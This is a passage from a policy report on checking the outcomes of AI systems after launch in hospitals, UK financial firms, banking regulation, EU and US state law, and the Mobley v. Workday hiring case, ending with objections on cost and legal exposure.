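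| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58.1% |

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites the 58.1% as a sign of systemic failure and says most of these hospitals had no continuous way to detect a model getting worse. But the 58.1% counts hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, and another fifth monitored some. The figures are also self-reported, so a hospital that recalculated an AUC once a year could say it monitored its models without knowing whether any patient did better.

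Use has spread since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 66% used predictive AI. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, describes an industry survey in which 93% of health systems were deploying AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

IHI recommends that a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist share responsibility for each model. At a minimum, a hospital should set how often it monitors a tool, which measures it reports and what result triggers a formal review of whether to keep the tool. IHI also wants hospitals to track whether staff use the tool as intended. It admits that most health systems lack the staff and money to do all this fully, and that methods for generative AI are still unsettled.

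Outside pressure is growing slowly. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. It includes monitoring and validation of safety performance, according to HIT Consultant.

### The UK regulator's reviews

Since 2023, the Consumer Duty set by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do. This monitoring covers all of a firm's business, not only AI. The FCA published a review of it on 27 July 2026.

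According to *FCA Review*, a summary by the law firm CMS, better firms defined a good outcome for each product and at each stage, from application to closing the account. One firm examined data on rejected applicants to see whether its sales channels were reaching the intended customers. Another, which sold high-risk investments, looked for customers whose deposits seemed too high for their declared income, because they might be borrowing to trade. It checked on their welfare and closed some accounts.

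Weaker firms could not explain their thresholds. The FCA suggests basing them on a firm's own history or on published benchmarks. History is convenient, but if a firm has always treated customers badly, a threshold based on its past will allow that treatment to continue.

Firms most often fell short late in the process. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, lists insufficient testing of remediation as a common weakness, and CMS says the weakest firms "stopped somewhere in the middle" between finding a problem and showing that they had fixed it. Good firms gave each action an owner and a date, then checked whether customers were better off. Corrective action could include contacting customers who had already been harmed and reopening their cases.

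The review's best AI example is less convincing as evidence about outcomes. A firm introduced in-app chat with AI routing, which cut the average first response time from 22 hours to under two minutes and the time to resolve a query from four days to under three hours. Customers probably welcomed the faster service, but the times don't show whether the answers were right, and the FCA itself criticises firms for using operational measures in place of customer outcomes.

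In October the FCA addressed AI directly in *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and test programmes. According to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples concentrate on three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, accountability, and keeping services running. They explain how existing rules apply to AI and add no new ones. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, highlights the danger of relying too heavily on suppliers. Under the Consumer Duty, a lender remains responsible for its customers' outcomes even when a supplier does the work.

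Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect enforcement and warn that the FCA has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms. On 24 November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for agentic products, in which AI takes actions as well as giving answers. It addresses these expectations to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

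### R-BED, a proposal for evidence that expires

An agent that can move money or change a repayment plan needs more than a test of its answers. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a way to connect evidence about such a system to a decision about whether to keep using it. The name stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design. It starts from the expected loss caused by failures:

E[L] = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

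For a given set-up of the system, the expected loss is the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure gets past the safeguards and causes harm, times the average size of that harm. Suppose a lender's agent gets the repayment plan wrong in 1% of conversations, staff miss 40% of those errors, and each missed error costs a customer $2,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.4 × $2,000 = $8 per conversation. The lender could halve it by halving either the agent's error rate or the share of errors that staff miss.

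Srivastava treats harm from correct behaviour as a separate category, because a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt people, as an accurate forecast of health spending can. Large or irreversible harms also need their own assessment, since an average can make a rare disaster look small.

Each claim about the system needs evidence, and the tester must set the pass mark before testing. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent trials without an error. A safeguard gets credit only if someone has measured how well it works. To measure human review, testers slip deliberate errors into a normal workload and count how many the reviewers catch.

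The most distinctive idea is that evidence goes out of date. Every result has a review date and a list of the parts of the system it depends on. If a vendor makes a major change to the underlying model, results that depend critically on that model become invalid. A minor change requires a retest, and a small patch requires a review. The organisation then decides whether to deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate or stop. A fix counts as a new claim that needs its own evidence. Amsterdam could have used this rule when its correction to Smart Check produced a different bias.

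Srivastava states that nobody has validated the framework empirically. Its worked example is an invented refund agent, and a record can satisfy all of the framework's rules while the system it describes is unsafe. Slow outcomes are another problem, because a lender that changes its model every year would keep invalidating evidence on two-year defaults before that evidence arrived.

### What the law requires after launch

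Most of the rules below require some monitoring, records or explanations after an organisation starts using a system, but few require the organisation to find out what happened to the people affected.

| Rules | Who has to act | Main duties after launch | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Compare predictions with results | Current, but not enforceable |
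| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Keep logs, monitor, report serious incidents, explain decisions | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US medical-device law | Mainly manufacturers | Report injuries, malfunctions and safety corrections | In force |
| Colorado's replacement AI law | Developers and deployers | Explain unfavourable decisions, allow corrections and human review | Due in January 2027 |
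| California privacy rules | Larger businesses | Give notice, explain decisions, offer an opt-out or an appeal | January 2027 for existing uses |
| California employment rules | Employers | Keep automated-decision data for four years | In force since October 2025 |

The bank guidance comes closest to outcome-based assurance in its method. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with two other bank regulators in 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If errors persist beyond the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. This also applies to vendor models, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

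However, the guidance defines model risk as the chance of adverse financial consequences, so a bank could follow it without ever checking whether a borrower could afford the loan. The regulators also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

This guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still have to govern these systems, but the guidance doesn't cover how. A bank that replaces a conventional scoring model with a language model that reads applications has no established method of outcomes analysis for the new system, as it did for the old one. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. In it, the OCC said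 the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. These systems must record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a bad hiring round, but a lender that tracks defaults over two years would need to keep its decision records for much longer.

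Under the Act, a provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers. A deployer must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time after a death. A gradual rise in loan arrears might not qualify as a serious incident, because the definition centres on serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights.

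People affected by certain high-risk decisions will have a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Europeans have some rights in the meantime. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data protection law entitled an Austrian customer to an intelligible explanation of how an automated credit check had used her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after the check. Such an explanation can reveal a wrong input, but it doesn't show whether the same model is making wrong decisions about thousands of other people.

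In the United States, a manufacturer of an AI medical device must generally tell the FDA within ten working days if it corrects or withdraws the product to reduce a risk to health. The agency can order follow-up studies of certain devices. Manufacturers can get planned model updates approved in advance if they set out how they will test each one. But there is no general duty to track how patients fare once hospitals use a device, and *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* lists monitoring after sale among four critical gaps in US regulation.

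State duties can shrink quickly, as they did in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to review high-risk systems every year and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general. The legislature delayed the act and then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision will be able to ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and seek a human review. But the new law drops the annual reviews and the duty to report discrimination, so it will do less than the 2024 act would have done to reveal patterns of discrimination.

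California's privacy rules likewise give people rights over significant automated decisions, including decisions about jobs, loans and health care. Their reach over lenders and hospitals is limited, because the underlying privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial and medical privacy laws already cover. The state's employment rules are more useful for following outcomes, because they require employers to keep automated-decision data for four years, and investigators could match that data to payroll records.

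### Mobley v. Workday and the question of who is responsible

When a hiring system rejects people unfairly, the vendor that built the tool and the employer that made the decision can each blame the other. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is testing whether a vendor can be liable directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that more than 100 employers using Workday's software rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

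Workday argues that it supplies software and that its customers control whom they hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company could still be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that its tools recommended some candidates and rejected others. Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no human had reviewed his application. Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. Her reasoning would not make every software company liable, since a spreadsheet, for example, only applies a filter the employer has chosen.

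In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, so other applicants aged 40 or over could be invited to join. Workday had said in its filings that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. That figure doesn't measure how many of those rejections its AI influenced. In July 2025 the judge extended the case to HiredScore, an AI product Workday had bought, and told the company to identify the customers that used it.

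In March 2026 the judge rejected Workday's argument that the ban on age-related disparate impact protects existing employees but not applicants. The federal government's retreat from disparate-impact enforcement does not stop private cases like this one. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminated.

To decide that, the parties will need to join Workday's scores to the employers' hiring records. Only Workday can look for a fault across all its hundreds of customers, but it has less reason to do so if courts hold only employers responsible. Employers have less reason to check the cut-offs they choose if only Workday is liable. Shared liability gives both a reason to keep records, but also to blame each other. A contract can help by stating who monitors outcomes, who must pass on evidence of harm and who can suspend the tool.

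### The objections on cost and legal exposure

Monitoring outcomes takes money that a small hospital could spend on nurses. IHI acknowledges this and recommends focusing monitoring on tools that affect the treatment of very sick patients, with lighter checks on scheduling software. The FCA also lets smaller firms use fewer indicators if they can show how they find and deal with harm.

Sharing results helps small organisations with both their financial and statistical problems. Ten hospitals that each make 200 decisions a month could pool their results and detect the rise from 2% to 3% in two months instead of 19. Pooling works best for detecting a fault in the shared model. If only one hospital is harming patients, because its staff mute the alerts, results from the other nine will dilute the signal, so that hospital still needs its own checks.

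The objection about legal exposure is harder to answer. A chart showing that harm rose in March and that nobody acted until October would help a claimant's lawyer, so a cautious company may choose not to make one. Alternatively, it could have its lawyers commission the analysis, which might then be protected by legal privilege, but the findings may not reach the engineers and managers who could fix the problem.

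Failing to check for harm also carries risks. Under California's employment rules, an employer's anti-bias testing and its response to the results are relevant to a discrimination claim. British firms have to show the FCA what they found and what they changed. Correcting a fault early also means fewer people to compensate. If a fault harms two more people a month, a lender that corrects it after seven months has harmed about 14 people, compared with 38 if it waits 19 months.

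These replies work only for organisations that are willing to act on what they find. The law could make it less risky for other organisations to look for harm. US lenders already have a limited privilege under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If a lender voluntarily tests itself for discrimination and corrects what it finds, applicants and regulators generally cannot use the results against it. Under the regulation, the privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as customers. It does not cover comparing a model's decisions with later repayments, because that is an analysis of existing loan files. Extending the privilege to these comparisons would encourage lenders to make them, but it would also keep some evidence from the borrowers they had harmed. A fair version would protect the analysis only if the lender compensated those borrowers.
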